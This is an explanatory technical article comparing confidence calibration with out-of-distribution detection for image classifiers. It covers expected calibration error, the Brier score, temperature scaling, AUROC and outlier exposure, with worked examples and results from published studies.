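# Data for calibrating a classifier's confidence on out-of-distribution inputs, compared with data for detecting such inputs

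## What do calibration error and out-of-distribution detection measure?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph "cat", "dog" or "horse", or a chest X-ray "diseased" or "no finding". Developers train it on labelled examples, and it works best on in-distribution (ID) inputs, which come from the same distribution as those examples. Inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). A classifier in use will receive some of these too, such as X-rays from a hospital's new scanner or a photograph of a giraffe, and it often misclassifies them with no outward sign of error.

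Calibration adjusts a classifier's confidence to match the rate at which its predictions are right. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags or ranks inputs by whether they come from outside the training distribution. The two tasks need different data. A detector needs examples of unfamiliar inputs, but those examples alone don't show how often the classifier is right on shifted inputs, which calibration requires.

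### From raw scores to confidence

For each input, a neural-network classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a network that sorts pictures of cats, dogs and horses gives a photograph the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for horse. The network predicts "cat". Its confidence, the probability it gives to the class it predicts, is 0.67.

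Nothing in that arithmetic guarantees that such predictions are right 67% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be right. The definition concerns groups of predictions, so one wrong answer at 0.8 proves nothing. It also depends on which inputs go into the group: a classifier can be well calibrated on one distribution and badly calibrated on another.

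### Calibration error and the Brier score

Hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence, so nobody can check the definition directly. The usual workaround is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence. In each bin $B_m$, compare the share of right predictions, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

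$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

For example, suppose a network classifies 100 photographs, which are grouped into two bins, one for confidences up to 0.5 and one for those above. The lower bin holds 40 photographs with an average confidence of 0.45. The network gets 20 of them right, so its accuracy is 0.50 and the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.05. The upper bin holds 60 photographs with an average confidence of 0.90. The network gets 45 of them right, so its accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the photographs gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11, or 11%.

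If all 100 photographs go into a single bin, accuracy is 0.65, average confidence is 0.72, and the ECE drops to 7%, even though the network is the same. The drop occurs because underconfidence in the lower bin cancels some of the overconfidence in the upper one. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, point out that there is no consensus on how many bins to use (10, 15 and 20 are common) or where to put them, and that binned ECE is a biased estimate of the true error. They prefer to read the E as "estimated". A difference of half a percentage point between two methods on a small test set is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

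The gaps that started this field were much larger. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and measured an ECE of 16.5% with 15 bins. A five-layer network with a 1990s design had an ECE of 4.9%. The deeper network was more accurate but far more overconfident. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence in them.

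ECE has a blind spot. A network that gives each of three equally common classes a probability of one third, whatever the picture, has a confidence of 0.33 and an accuracy of 0.33. Its ECE is zero and it is useless. The Brier score catches this. For $N$ inputs and $C$ classes it is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\left(\hat{p}_k^{\,i} - y_k^{\,i}\right)^2,$$

where $\hat{p}_k^{\,i}$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $k$ for input $i$, and $y_k^{\,i}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. The useless network scores 0.67, while a network that is always right and always certain scores 0, though both have an ECE of zero. For the photograph with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the score is 0.18 if the animal is a cat and 1.02 if it is a dog.

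The Brier score improves with accuracy because it also depends on how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, which statisticians call refinement. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hypothetical tumour classifier whose "malignant" verdicts are right 70% of the time and whose "benign" verdicts are right 80% of the time. Replacing its confidence with 0.7 on every malignant verdict and 0.8 on every benign one would make its calibration look excellent, but a doctor could no longer see which malignant verdicts were doubtful.

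Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, report both measures for this reason. The Brier score has the advantage of needing no bins, but harder inputs raise it even if confidence falls exactly as much as accuracy does. A worse Brier score after a shift therefore does not show on its own that calibration has failed.

### Temperature scaling

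A calibrator is a function, fitted after training, that turns a classifier's raw outputs into better confidences. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for this purpose, is the simplest calibrator in wide use. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.87. As $T$ grows, confidence falls towards one divided by the number of classes, here 0.33. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

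To find $T$, we freeze the classifier, run it on a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training, and keep the logits. We then choose the temperature with the lowest negative log-likelihood, which is the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. It is small when that probability is high and grows steeply when it is low.

Suppose an artificial calibration set holds 100 photographs, of which 51 show cats, 31 dogs and 18 horses, and the network gives every photograph the logits 2, 1 and 0 for those three classes. It predicts "cat" every time and is right 51% of the time, at a confidence of 67%. The negative log-likelihood is 1.08 at $T = 1$, 1.02 at $T = 2$ and 1.04 at $T = 4$. The search settles very near 2, where confidence is 51% and so matches the accuracy. On real data the logits vary from one input to the next, and the same temperature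 has to be used for all of them. This often works well. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Guo and colleagues state that results like that one depend on the training, calibration and test sets all coming from the same distribution. The temperature reflects how often the classifier is right on the calibration set, and the fitting procedure uses no other inputs.

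### How researchers score a detector

A detector computes an OOD score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. One simple, standard baseline is the classifier's confidence with the sign reversed, so that the least confident predictions get the highest scores.

The most common measure of a detector's quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, with half credit for a tie. Suppose two OOD pictures score 0.9 and 0.5, and three ID pictures score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The OOD picture has the higher score in five of the six possible OOD-ID pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random guessing gives 50%. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and on which inputs are OOD, so a researcher can compute it without class labels and without knowing whether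 the classifier was right.

The AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a detector in use has only one, so researchers also use the false positive rate at a fixed true positive rate, usually 95% (FPR95). This is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, measured both for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their method, outlier exposure, trains a classifier to give near-uniform predictions on examples from outside the task. Without that training, and with plain confidence as the score, the AUROC averaged 89.3% over eight kinds of outlier, and the FPR95 averaged 34.9%. In a stream of 10,000 pictures that includes 100 outliers, this detector would catch 95 outliers and raise about 3,450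 false alarms.

FPR95 has two opposite definitions, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Hendrycks and colleagues fix the share of OOD inputs caught and report the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, sets the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass and reports the share of OOD inputs that also pass. The two numbers can differ a good deal for the same detector.

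### Three kinds of shift, and the right confidence under each

"Out-of-distribution" covers several different situations, and the network for cats, dogs and horses can meet all of them.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the classes and the relation between input and label stay the same. For example, the photographs may be blurred because they come from a cheap camera. A blurred photograph of a dog should still be labelled "dog", and the network can still classify it correctly, though probably less often. The network's confidence should match its accuracy on the new inputs. If predictions made with 0.9 confidence are correct 60% of the time on blurred photographs, their confidence should be 0.6.

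Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* that their network classified 96.2% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only 69.8% of artificially corrupted ones, while its ECE rose from 1.5% to 14.8%. Accuracy fell by 26 points and calibration error grew by only 13, so confidence must also have fallen, but not by enough. If it had fallen in step with accuracy at every confidence level, calibration would not have worsened. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) derive a necessary and sufficient condition for confidence to stay calibrated under covariate shift. The condition is weaker than requiring the old and new input distributions to match, so some covariate shifts do not harm calibration.

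Under semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the classifier's classes. If somebody uploads the giraffe photograph, the network must still answer "cat", "dog" or "horse". Every possible answer is wrong, so accuracy is zero and confidence should be as low as the classifier can make it. With three classes, however, the largest softmax probability cannot be less than one third. Hendrycks and colleagues, who count outliers as misclassified when they measure calibration, suggest rescaling confidence so that one third becomes zero and one stays one. A drawback is that the rescaling applies to every input, so the cat photograph's confidence would drop from 0.67 to 0.50.

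Semantic shift is thus the only case in which we can know the right confidence without labels. It is enough to know that an input, such as a giraffe, is not a cat, dog or horse. For blurred dogs, we need labels to measure how often the network is right about them.

Label shift changes how common the classes are while each class looks the same as before. Suppose a network learned from equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a kennel now uses it on pictures in which dogs outnumber cats nine to one. For an ambiguous photograph, the network gives dog 0.6, cat 0.4 and horse practically nothing. If those probabilities were right for the training data, the odds of a dog were 1.5 to 1. At the kennel the odds are nine times higher, 13.5 to 1, so the right confidence is 0.93, which is again the accuracy on such photographs after the shift. This time the shift has made the network underconfident when it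 predicts a dog and overconfident when it predicts a cat.

These usually occur together in real data. Roschewitz and colleagues trained a chest X-ray classifier on one public collection and tested it on another, and the scanner, the patient population and the frequency of disease all differed between the two. The target distribution, which is the distribution of inputs the classifier receives in use, may also mix inputs that have a right answer with some that have none. If predictions at a given confidence are right 90% of the time on ordinary photographs, and one in ten of the inputs at that confidence is a giraffe, for which no answer is right, the right confidence for the whole group is 0.81.

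### Which shifts the two literatures have tested

In a footnote, Tian and colleagues observe that detection papers mostly test semantic shift, while calibration papers mostly test covariate shift. They call semantic shift "concept shift", a term that in other work means that the correct label for the same input has changed. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they use corrupted CIFAR-10 images to test covariate shift and CIFAR-100, whose classes do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10, to test semantic shift. A set of photographed house numbers has both kinds of shift.

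The division has lasted. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark for detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe the standard setting as a test of semantic shift alone and say that most existing work uses it. *COOkeD* (2025), a detection method, treats covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution by definition. Dong and colleagues, by contrast, still frame their 2026 calibration method around covariate shift. Hendrycks and colleagues are among the exceptions, since they measured calibration on test sets that were half outliers.

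So a detection paper's AUROC and a calibration paper's ECE measure different things, usually on different inputs. A method that does well on giraffes may never have been tested on blurred dogs.

Detection researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a blurred photograph of a dog. Tian and colleagues count corrupted photographs as OOD and give a detector credit for finding them. Plain confidence reached an AUROC of 70.6% on that test, against 88.9% for CIFAR-100 images. Zhang and colleagues also run a "full-spectrum" test, which includes covariate-shifted photographs among the ID inputs and counts flagging them as an error. A detector that scored corrupted and clean photographs alike would behave as the full-spectrum test requires, but would get 50% on Tian and colleagues' corrupted images, the same as guessing. There is no such dispute about calibration, because the network's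 confidence on blurred dogs should equal the rate at which it classifies them correctly.

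## Why can a classifier succeed at one task and fail at the other?

AUROC depends only on the order of a classifier's confidences, while ECE depends on their values. A network can therefore be less confident on every giraffe picture than on any cat picture, even though its confidences are far from its accuracy. Its confidences can also match its average accuracy perfectly without helping to tell which pictures show giraffes.

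### The same order with different numbers

Applying any strictly increasing function to a classifier's confidences leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change the ECE a great deal. Squaring, for example, turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.6 into 0.36. The AUROC stays the same because it depends only on how the confidences of OOD inputs rank against those of ID inputs, and squaring preserves that ranking. But if predictions at 0.9 were right 90% of the time, squaring makes their confidence nine points too low.

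Suppose a test set holds 100 ID photographs and 100 semantic outliers. An overconfident network gives every ID photograph a confidence of 0.95 and gets 95 of them right. It gives every outlier 0.90 and gets none right. Every outlier has a lower confidence than every ID photograph, so the AUROC is 100%. Confidence matches accuracy exactly on the ID photographs but exceeds it by 0.90 on the outliers, which make up half the set, so the ECE is 0.45. The choice of bins makes no difference. With all 200 inputs in one bin, average confidence is 0.925 and accuracy is 0.475, which again gives 0.45.

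Another network, called the flat network, makes the same predictions but gives all 200 inputs a confidence of 0.475. It is right on 95 of the 200, or 47.5%, so its ECE is zero. But every outlier ties with every ID photograph, so its AUROC is 50%, the same as guessing.

The two aims are compatible in this example. Lowering only the outliers' confidence, from 0.90 to 0, would give an AUROC of 100% and an ECE of zero. But a good score on one measure isn't evidence of a good score on the other. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) similarly concludes that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated without usefully ranking right predictions above wrong ones, or the reverse.

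### Calibration depends on how many outliers there are

Few classifiers in use receive one outlier for every ordinary input. Here are the same two networks when outliers make up only 1% of the inputs:

| Network | ECE with 50% outliers | ECE with 1% outliers | AUROC in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident (0.95 on ID, 0.90 on outliers) | 0.45 | 0.009 | 100% |
| Flat (0.475 on everything) | 0 | 0.47 | 50% |

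The networks' outputs on each kind of photograph have not changed, but the overconfident network's gap of 0.90 on outliers now has a weight of only 1% in its ECE. The flat network is now right about 94% of the time and still reports 47.5% confidence. The overconfident network has the lower ECE until outliers make up about 26% of the mix, after which the flat network does. The mix doesn't affect the AUROC, which compares one random outlier with one random ID input.

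Jaeger and colleagues tested a network much like the overconfident one. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10. Its ECE on ordinary test images was 0.01. They then added photos of house numbers as outliers, which made up about 74% of the combined set. Confidence separated the house numbers from the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 98.8%, yet the ECE was 0.69. If nearly all of that error is overconfidence, the network's average confidence on house numbers was about 0.9. If outliers made up only 1% of the set, the same outputs would give an ECE of about 0.02.

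An ECE measured on a mixture therefore depends on both the network and the mixture. Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration on sets that were half outliers, so their figures would not apply to a service that rarely receives any. To calibrate for a mixture, a developer needs at least a rough idea of the outlier share in use, which a folder of outlier pictures doesn't provide. A low overall ECE can also hide poor calibration on the outliers. Even with an ECE of 0.009, the overconfident network gives a wrong answer with 0.90 confidence to anyone who uploads a picture of a giraffe.

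A network that gave a confidence of 0 to outliers, which it always got wrong, and 0.95 to in-distribution photographs, which it got right 95% of the time, would be calibrated whatever share of the inputs were outliers. The share matters most when both groups get the same confidence, because that confidence then has to match the average accuracy across both. Better detection therefore makes calibration easier to the extent that it separates the confidences of the two groups.

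### What each task needs to know about an example

To score or train a detector, we need to know whether each example is in-distribution, whereas to calibrate a classifier, we need to know whether its prediction was right. Knowing that an example is out-of-distribution doesn't always tell us whether the prediction was right. If a classifier has a dog class but no giraffe class, any prediction it makes for a giraffe is wrong, but it may still classify a blurred dog correctly.

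Whether a prediction was right also depends on the classifier. If the network is retrained, its answer for the blurred dog may change from wrong to right, even though the photograph is the same. Records of right and wrong predictions therefore go out of date when the classifier changes, even if the class labels and the ID or OOD labels are still correct.

Jaeger and colleagues criticise detection research because many papers state that their purpose is to catch a classifier's failures, but then test against an outlier label that ignores whether the classifier failed. Under the usual protocol, a detector is penalised for giving a high OOD score to an ID photograph that the classifier got wrong.

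### The lowest confidence a softmax can give

With $K$ classes, the lowest possible confidence is $1/K$, or one third for cats, dogs and horses. Every prediction on an outlier is wrong, so the ECE on a test set of outliers alone is at least $1/K$, which is 0.1% for a thousand classes, 10% for ten and 50% for two. If a network labels every image "diseased" or "no finding", and its confidence is the larger of two probabilities that add up to one, it cannot be calibrated on pictures that aren't X-rays, whatever data its calibrator was fitted on.

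This floor doesn't affect detection. If a two-class network gives all outliers 0.5 and all ID inputs more than 0.5, the AUROC is 100%.

For networks with many classes, the floor is usually a minor concern. The vision transformer's confidence on house numbers could have been as low as 0.1, but it probably averaged about 0.9. Jaeger and colleagues also tried the largest logit as a score. Logits aren't probabilities, so they converted it into a confidence with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to the chance of being right and has no floor at $1/K$. The ECE on the mixture with house numbers was then 0.33, which is still poor, even though the largest logit separated the two groups with an AUROC of 99.5%. They warn that this result can't be compared fairly with softmax confidence, which they did not rescale.

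### What temperature scaling does to each measure

Temperature scaling changes confidence values but nearly preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence, and with two classes it preserves the ranking exactly. The confidence is then $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/T})$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two logits, so the input with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), on when reasoning models should decline to answer, also notes that scaling with two options never changes the ranking.

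With more classes, the confidence depends on several gaps:

$$\text{confidence}_T = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j} e^{-\Delta_j/T}}$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is the largest logit minus the logit of class $j$, and the sum runs over all the other classes. Changing the temperature can now reverse the order of two inputs' confidences. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example in which two inputs have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 at $T=1$, and 0.411 and 0.428 at $T=3$. Logits of 1, 0, 0 for the first input and 3, 2.9, 0 for the second produce these numbers. At a low temperature, confidence depends mostly on the gap between the two largest logits. This gap is only 0.1 for the second input, so its confidence is lower. At a high temperature, the classes with much smaller logits also affect confidence. The second input's third logit is far below its largest, so its confidence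 is now higher than the first input's.

Such swaps have little effect on detection in practice. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (Kim and Kwon, 2024) applied several existing calibrators and a new one to a network trained on CIFAR-100. It measured ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images and on corrupted ones, which test covariate shift, and AUROC against Textures, a set of photographed surfaces that tests semantic shift.

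| Calibrator | ECE, clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 against Textures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.79% | 74.21% |
| Temperature scaling | 11.21% | 74.84% |
| Spline (fits a smooth curve) | 7.52% | 73.76% |
| Multi-class isotonic regression (fits a non-decreasing function) | 8.14% | 71.73% |

Temperature scaling halved the ECE and raised the AUROC by 0.63 points. The spline and isotonic calibrators reduced the ECE further, but both lowered the AUROC below its uncalibrated value. The two columns come from different test images, so the table doesn't show how well these calibrators worked on the textures.

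Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, ran a larger test. They trained networks on 266 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used 266 other classes from it as semantic outliers. Temperature scaling reduced ECE by up to 30% but barely affected detection. For one standard 50-layer network, the ECE went from 5.0% to 4.6%, while the AUROC fell from 86.9% to 86.4%. They scored outliers by entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probabilities over the classes, but their result is similar to Kim and Kwon's, where the AUROC rose by less than one point.

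Calibrators that merge different confidences into one can damage a ranking more. Histogram binning sorts predictions into perhaps ten bins by confidence and gives every prediction in a bin the same confidence. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that this lowered the AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones, because it erased the differences within each bin.

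Conversely, the ranking of confidences can get much worse while their values hardly change. Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded about 82% of their CIFAR-10 transformer's confidences to exactly 1. The rounding changed each confidence by less than a ten-millionth, far too little to affect ECE. But it turned a large part of the ranking into ties, and the AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones was 85.9%, compared with 94.9% in 64-bit arithmetic.

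### Ranking a classifier's own errors

Those last two AUROCs measure performance on a third task, misclassification detection (also called failure prediction), which is to give wrong predictions lower confidence than right ones. Scoring it requires knowing whether each prediction was right, as scoring calibration does, but only the ranking of the confidences matters, as in OOD detection. It is therefore a good test of whether a method that improves calibration or OOD detection has made confidence more informative in general.

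Better calibration often hasn't improved failure prediction, the task of using confidence to tell right predictions from wrong ones. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) tested popular calibration methods and confirmed that they improved calibration, but most of them made failure prediction worse, including on ImageNet, and temperature scaling hardly helped it. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), found that many OOD detection methods also made failure prediction worse, and it offers an explanation for each case. Calibration methods often correct overconfidence by lowering average confidence to match accuracy, which doesn't require separating right predictions from wrong ones. The flat network, which gives every input the same confidence, is the extreme case. OOD detection methods tend to make the classifier underconfident on ID inputs that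 it gets right, which brings its confidence in those predictions closer to its confidence in wrong ones.

A developer can directly optimize how confidence ranks predictions. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) chooses the temperature that gives the lowest area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) on held-out labelled data. The AURC is the error rate among the predictions that remain after the least confident ones are rejected, averaged over all possible rejection rates. Temperature scaling normally uses the same kind of data, but the temperature that ranks best may not be the one that calibrates best.

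Jaeger and colleagues compared a dozen confidence scores on six datasets, testing them on corrupted inputs, unseen subclasses and entirely new classes. No published method beat plain softmax confidence across all these conditions. Scores from detection research did better mainly on outliers from a completely different context, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles.

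Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes, can be better than plain confidence at detecting outliers but worse at ranking the network's own errors. With a transformer trained on CIFAR-100, it reached an AUROC of 94.3% on CIFAR-10 outliers, against 91.9% for plain confidence. At ranking errors on ordinary test images, it scored 83.0%, against 90.3% for plain confidence. In another test, a network learned broad categories such as fish and then had to classify kinds of fish that were missing from the training data. This is a covariate shift, because "fish" is still the right answer. The distance was little better than guessing at picking out errors in this test, scoring 57.6% against 81.8% for plain confidence.

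*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) finds the same conflict between two networks trained on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and the other with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as outliers, but its confidence scores were worse at separating its errors from its correct predictions.

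One proposed remedy is to use two scores, each with its own threshold, and accept a prediction only if it passes both. With confidence alone, the average error rate among accepted predictions was 36.8% when the outliers were very different from CIFAR-100. Adding the detection score that worked best on such outliers reduced it to 31.3%. On outliers that resembled CIFAR-100, adding the same score reduced the error rate only from 20.2% to 20.1%. These figures use the best pair of thresholds for the test data, so adding a second score could not have made them worse.

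Li and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. They chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the outliers, then tested on handwritten digits. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is higher when the classifier accepts many correct predictions and few wrong ones. Using the two scores together gave an F1 of 26.0, compared with 24.9 for the better single score. Thresholds chosen on the test data would have given 31.9. Ranking inputs requires no calibration, but the best value for a fixed threshold depends on which outliers the classifier encounters.

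### Do both tasks just need lower confidence under shift?

The two tasks can arguably be treated as one. *Bag of Coins* (2025) describes a reliable model as one that is calibrated on ID data and has low confidence on OOD data. Kim and Kwon point out that under semantic shift, lower confidence always means better calibration. A method that lowered confidence only on unfamiliar inputs would then improve both calibration and detection.

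The best evidence for this view comes from *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023), which studied networks that classify every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The networks learned from European cities in good daytime weather and were tested under covariate shift, on Indian roads and on scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The most successful calibrator used a small additional network to predict a temperature for each pixel. Although it was fitted only on the European scenes, it reduced calibration error in bad weather, ranked errors there much better, and improved OOD detection somewhat. It gave unfamiliar images higher temperatures and so lower confidence, which a single temperature cannot do because it applies equally to familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

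Another calibrator in the same study improved detection but hardly improved calibration on the shifted images. It sorted the calibration images into clusters and fitted one temperature to each. Unfamiliar images mostly landed in clusters with high temperatures, so the classifier's confidence on them fell relative to its confidence on familiar images. That was enough for detection, but calibration required confidence to fall by the right amount.

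Under covariate shift, calibration and detection can conflict. Suppose a network is right 95% of the time in both clear weather and fog, with a confidence of 0.95 in both. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for detecting fog, with an AUROC of 50%. Lowering its confidence in fog would improve detection but make it underconfident. Something like this may explain why de Jorge and colleagues also found that networks that segmented the scenes more accurately were generally worse at detecting the shift, and that a small, older 18-layer network detected it best. The conflict arises because the same confidence is used for both tasks. A detector with a separate score could flag the fog without changing the confidence.

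Under label shift, the aims of the two tasks differ even more. At the kennel where dogs outnumber cats nine to one, the right confidence for the ambiguous photograph rose from 0.6 to 0.93, so lowering confidence whenever the inputs change would make calibration worse.

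## What outlier data does a detector need, and what does training on it cost?

Many detectors need no outliers. Their scores come from the outputs or internal features of a classifier trained only on ID data. Examples are plain confidence, the Mahalanobis distance, and the energy score, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The developer can also set the threshold on ID data, usually so that 95% of held-out ID inputs pass. This fixes the false alarm rate at 5%, but measuring how many outliers the detector catches requires testing it on outliers.

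These detectors are weak because a classifier learns only what helps it tell its own classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an 18-layer network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but its internal features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because nothing in its training required it to learn how the two differ. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the ID pictures with an AUROC of 53.7%, hardly better than guessing.

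Li and colleagues also measured how much knowing the outliers in advance would help. In networks trained on ImageNet, they kept only the directions in feature space that best separated ID images from a particular set of outliers. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but the best directions for one set of outliers worsened detection of other sets. Outlier examples therefore provide information that ID data lack, though some of it applies only to outliers of the same kind.

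### How outlier exposure works

Outlier exposure is the best-known way to use such examples in training. Hendrycks and colleagues took a trained classifier and trained it a little further on labelled ID examples and unlabelled auxiliary outliers together. The training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x')\right],$$

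where $f_k(x)$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes, and $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{aux}}$ are the distributions of ID examples and auxiliary outliers. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability on an outlier. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

If the network for cats, dogs and horses gives a giraffe probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for horse, the outlier term is 1.41. The term is smallest, at 1.10, when all three probabilities are one third. A training step changes each logit in proportion to the gap between its probability and one third, so it lowers the logit for cat and raises the other two.

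Outliers don't need labels, because the training target is the same for all of them, but someone has to make sure that they show none of the classifier's classes. For their CIFAR networks, Hendrycks and colleagues drew outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after removing every picture that also appears in CIFAR. Other photographs of CIFAR classes, such as dogs, remain in the collection, and training on them as outliers makes the network unsure about those classes.

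The gains were large. On CIFAR-10, the FPR95 (here, the share of ID images wrongly flagged) fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, which means about 940 false alarms instead of 3,450 in a stream of 10,000 images with 100 outliers. The AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. The FPR95 also fell from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.3% to 14.0% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The test outliers came from different datasets than the auxiliary outliers, and the researchers did not tune the method to the test outliers.

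### Which outliers worked in 2018

Hendrycks and colleagues compared sets of auxiliary outliers using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. Their test sets held one outlier for every five ID images, so random guessing would score about 17%.

In one experiment, researchers exposed a CIFAR-10 network to outliers from some of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The AUPR was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30, and 85.3% with 50. Further classes barely helped. The researchers concluded that the diversity of the outlier data matters, not just its size. This experiment is weak evidence for that, because adding classes also adds images. Two other results support the conclusion better. Cutting the web pictures to 50,000 hardly worsened detection, whereas the 50,000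 training images of CIFAR-10, which cover only ten classes, hardly helped a CIFAR-100 network.

Artificial outliers did poorly. When the researchers used ID images with added noise as outliers, the network quickly memorised the look of the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. They also used a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce synthetic images, to make outliers near the boundaries between classes. Training on these raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Further training on real web pictures then raised it to 97.2%.

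Training on outliers that resemble the ID data can improve detection more than training on distant ones. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly after the researchers edited the outlier sentences to look more like the ID text. Without these edits, the network could tell the two apart by a superficial cue and learned little else. But giving the hardest outliers more weight slightly worsened detection of plain noise, even though it improved detection of the hardest test cases.

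The auxiliary outliers did not always have to resemble the test outliers. A network trained on photos of house numbers became better at detecting emojis after exposure to pictures from the web. But this was an easy case, since detection using that network's confidence alone already had an average AUROC of 98.0%.

### Does the benefit come from overlap with the test outliers?

Later work found that resemblance between auxiliary and test outliers matters more than the emoji result suggests. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved a bound that shows why it might. Under certain assumptions, a network $\hat{w}$ trained with outlier exposure satisfies, with high probability,

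$$R_D(\hat{w}) \le \min_{w}\left[R_I(w) + \alpha R_A(w)\right] + \alpha L\, W(D_O, D_A) + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right).$$

The left side is the loss that matters in use, the loss on ID inputs plus $\alpha$ times the loss on real outliers. The first term on the right is the lowest combined loss that any network in the family achieves on ID inputs and auxiliary outliers. $W(D_O, D_A)$ is the Wasserstein distance between real and auxiliary outliers, the smallest average distance that examples from one distribution must move to turn it into the other. $L$ limits how fast the outlier loss can change between nearby inputs. The last two terms shrink as the number of ID examples, $n$, and the number of auxiliary outliers, $m$, grow.

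Collecting more auxiliary outliers of the same kind shrinks only the last term, not the distance term. Because the inequality gives an upper bound, detection can be poor when the distance is large but doesn't have to be, so the bound is compatible with the emoji result.

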